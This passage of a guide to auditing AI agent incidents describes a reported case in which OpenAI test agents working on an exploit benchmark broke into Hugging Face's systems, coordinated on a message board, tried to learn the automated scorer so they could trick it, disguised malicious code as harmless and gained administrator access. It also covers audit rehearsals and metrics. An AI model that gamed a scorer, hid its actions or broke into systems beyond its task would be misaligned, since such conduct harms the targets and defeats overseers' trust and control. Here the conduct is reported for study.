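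The verdicts also help decide what to repair first. If the employee's stop had reached the contractor and the contractor had acted on it, the household would have kept its electricity even with the defective ticket. If the supplier had repaired only the ticket, the employee would have known about the ventilator and pressed the same button, but the stop still would not have reached the contractor. The employee might also have phoned, but nobody can be sure.

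So the cancellation comes first, but someone has to deal with the ticket soon afterward. The employee pressed stop because the case looked like a billing dispute. Another employee might have seen ordinary arrears, closed the ticket and let the order run.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

A person can read every entry in the disconnection case in a few minutes. In August 2026, investigators had to reconstruct a far larger incident. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, and some of its tasks were impossible.

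*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

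The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. According to The Indian Express, they could read the agents' logs only while they were there. They couldn't collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for it, so their evidence grew from one visit to the next. A transcript here is the record of one agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
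|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Not known at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. Most of the later ones came from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The larger set considerably changed the investigators' understanding. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project, and learned only on the last visit that it was an agent's name, usually one that gave hundreds of others their assignments.

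To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for whoever wrote each one. The search found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely agent behind six more, leaving one unexplained. The supplier could check 100 random tickets the same way, looking for the action that created each one.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said reconstructing those times wasn't feasible in the time available. The investigators looked for steps where an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 12:00 at step 100 and 12:20 at step 140, they would put step 110 at 12:05.

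A test of this method hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours out. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is less informative about the long stretches without any, where the errors are likely to be larger. If every receipt had included a clock time, no estimates would have been needed.

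By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held it, so they could have changed it before it was copied. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Some of the transcripts also contained false entries.

The investigators also couldn't test their explanations by rerunning the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

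### Scope, redactions and AI analysts

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's response. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the later break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

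OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can't normally tell a harmless redaction from one that hides the main finding.

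The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous", because it often accepted the reasoning of the agents it was studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code submission as a harmless one. Another analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and a third invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

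The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days. But the investigators could not have covered the material without them. The report's totals are more reliable than its anecdotes because they come from a nearly complete set of transcripts, while some of the anecdotes rest on summaries that nobody fully verified.

The supplier can avoid most of this problem because its cases are small. If it uses a model to search the logs, it should make the model cite an event identifier for every statement and have a person open each cited event. The person may still miss an altered record, as the people in the Hearsay tests usually did, so the comparison with an independent record has to come first.

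OpenAI published its own account of the whole incident, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt given to the agents. Outside readers therefore can't check the agents' instructions word for word.

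### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face, the target, had meanwhile reconstructed the attack by matching its own platform's logs with logs it recovered from an outside computer that the attackers had used as a base. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups over four and a half days, between 9 and 13 July. The count includes only the actions the company could recover. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026).

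Hugging Face also used AI for the analysis. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days and didn't send any stolen passwords or keys outside the company. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident. For an electricity supplier, the privacy of customers' conversations is probably the stronger reason to follow this advice.

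When Hugging Face published that disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack. Forlini reports that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. For a week after the attack, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the actions and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

The two reconstructions also differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. By then the agents had already found a way to produce the answers.

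The second explanation is better supported because the investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning, while Hugging Face had mostly commands and their results. When an agent searches a server for benchmark files, the command log looks the same whether it is looking for the answers or the marking scheme. Hugging Face's account of what the agents did doesn't depend on their motive. A review should likewise separate its findings about actions from its explanation of them, so that a mistake in the explanation doesn't discredit the findings.

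### Rehearsing a review

An organisation can rehearse a review to find out whether its records are good enough before a real incident happens. The organiser plants events in a test copy of the systems, deletes some of the records, and asks a review team for verdicts. The organiser knows what happened and what evidence is left, so they can tell whether each verdict is correct.

The table gives five rehearsals of the claim that an employee accepted the case.

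| Planted event | Deleted | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An employee accepts the ticket | Nothing | Supported |
| An employee accepts the ticket | The harness's log | Supported, because the case system's log is enough |
| An employee accepts the ticket | The field that identifies who accepted it | Undecidable, because software may have assigned the ticket |
| The agent never issues a handoff | Nothing | Contradicted |
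| The agent never issues a handoff | An hour of the case system's log | Undecidable |

The correct verdict depends on what evidence remains. In the last row, a team that answered "contradicted" would be making a mistake even though that is what happened, because it had no way of knowing.

Suppose the team reviews 40 cases and gets 34 right. In four of the other six, it answered "undecidable" when there was enough evidence to decide, perhaps because nobody thought to ask the contractor. In the remaining two, it answered "supported" although the necessary log was missing. Those two errors are more serious, because in a real case the supplier would have assured a household of something the supplier couldn't know. The score should show each kind of error separately. If 15 of the 40 cases were truly undecidable, a team that always answered "undecidable" would get 15 right and never make the serious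 error, but it would fail to resolve any of the 25 cases that had enough evidence.

Deletions in a rehearsal should resemble real losses, such as an expired retention period, a renamed field, or a vendor that sends only a screenshot. The organiser should not be on the review team, and can give a third party a sealed list of the correct answers beforehand. Vendors and the contractor should take part, and the export request should be real and timed. Disconnection orders must go to a meter in a workshop, because a mistake with a test account could cut off a real household.

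Organisers can plant only the failures they think of. Having a different team design every other rehearsal would help a little.

### Measuring the records

A rehearsal also allows an organisation to measure its records. Nian and colleagues define several measures of auditability, of which four are most useful here:

- Action coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions for which reviewers can recover at least one field.
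- Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that reviewers can recover for each of those covered actions. The necessary fields are the smallest set from which they could reconstruct the action's effect.
- Phase coverage is the share of a run's phases, such as an approval or a retry, that reviewers can identify from the record.
- The policy decidability rate is the share of rules for which reviewers can determine whether the agent complied.

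Suppose a rehearsal includes 20 relevant actions, and the log entry for each one needs five fields. The log has entries for 18 of the actions. Twelve of those entries have all five fields, and six have only three.

Action coverage = 18 ÷ 20 = 90%

Record fidelity = (12 × 1 + 6 × 0.6) ÷ 18 ≈ 87%

If the supplier deleted the six poor entries, fidelity would rise to 100% while coverage fell to 60%. A supplier that quotes only one figure may be hiding a bad result in the other.

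If the run had eight phases and reviewers can identify six, phase coverage is 75%. The two missing phases might be a two-second retry and a 90-minute wait for an employee, so Nian and colleagues also add up the missing time, which they call the gap burden. If reviewers can judge three of the supplier's four rules, the decidability rate is 75%. The fourth rule might be the one about disconnections, so the supplier should name any rules reviewers can't judge.

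These measures suit rehearsals because on an ordinary day nobody has a full list of what took place, and an action that left no record is missing from the count as well as from the log. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on what score is good enough. They have not yet tried a complete audit of a working system, and their experiments test separate parts of an audit using tools they built themselves.

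One of these is Aegis, the program whose checks delayed tool calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds. It works with 14 agent frameworks. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped or held 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records each call's tool, arguments, output, time and decision in a signed hash chain. It identifies the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of agents or people behind the call, so reviewers of a case that passed through several agents would still need the handoff records.

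### Recovering information when the logs are gone

Nian and colleagues also tested what reviewers can recover from a text written by several agents when the logs have disappeared. As each agent writes, their method slightly shifts its word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the keys can later use these patterns to work out which agent wrote which part.

In tests with groups of four to six agents in different arrangements, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. The order of turns it recovered was also close to the true one, with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

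In a harder test that removed everything identifying the agents, attribution accuracy fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. Accuracy this low would be a poor basis for blaming anyone. A random guess among four agents would be right 25% of the time, although the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the test required more than picking one of the four.

The organisation has to build the patterns in before the incident, and if it can do that, it can usually keep a log too. The method might help when a text has passed through other companies' systems and lost its identifiers. If the supplier found a handoff note with no author, the patterns might identify which of its agents wrote it. They would not show whether anyone read the note, or whether the contractor received a cancellation. Nian and colleagues say that this kind of recovery cannot check compliance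 or repair altered records.

### How many cases to check

Reviewers may also want to check a random sample of ordinary cases, such as 60 of last year's H-2 handoffs. If every ticket in the sample contained the medical fact, that would not prove the problem has gone away, because tickets outside the sample could still lack it.

If a share *p* of all tickets are defective, the chance that 60 random tickets are all sound is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. With *p* at 5%, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So a supplier with one defective ticket in twenty would still pass this check about once in every 22 attempts. To find the highest rate that the sample can't exclude at 95% confidence, set the chance to 5%:

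(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the limit, here 5%. If the supplier handles 2,000 H-2 cases a year, the sample is consistent with nearly 100 households having had a defective ticket. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 cases with no failures.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only four in five, the limit for 60 cases rises from 4.9% to about 6.1%. The calculation also assumes that every case could have been selected. A sample of tickets can't include households for which the agent never created a ticket, so the supplier should draw some cases from the conversation platform instead. It should also check extra cases with long conversations, because the handoff software cuts those.
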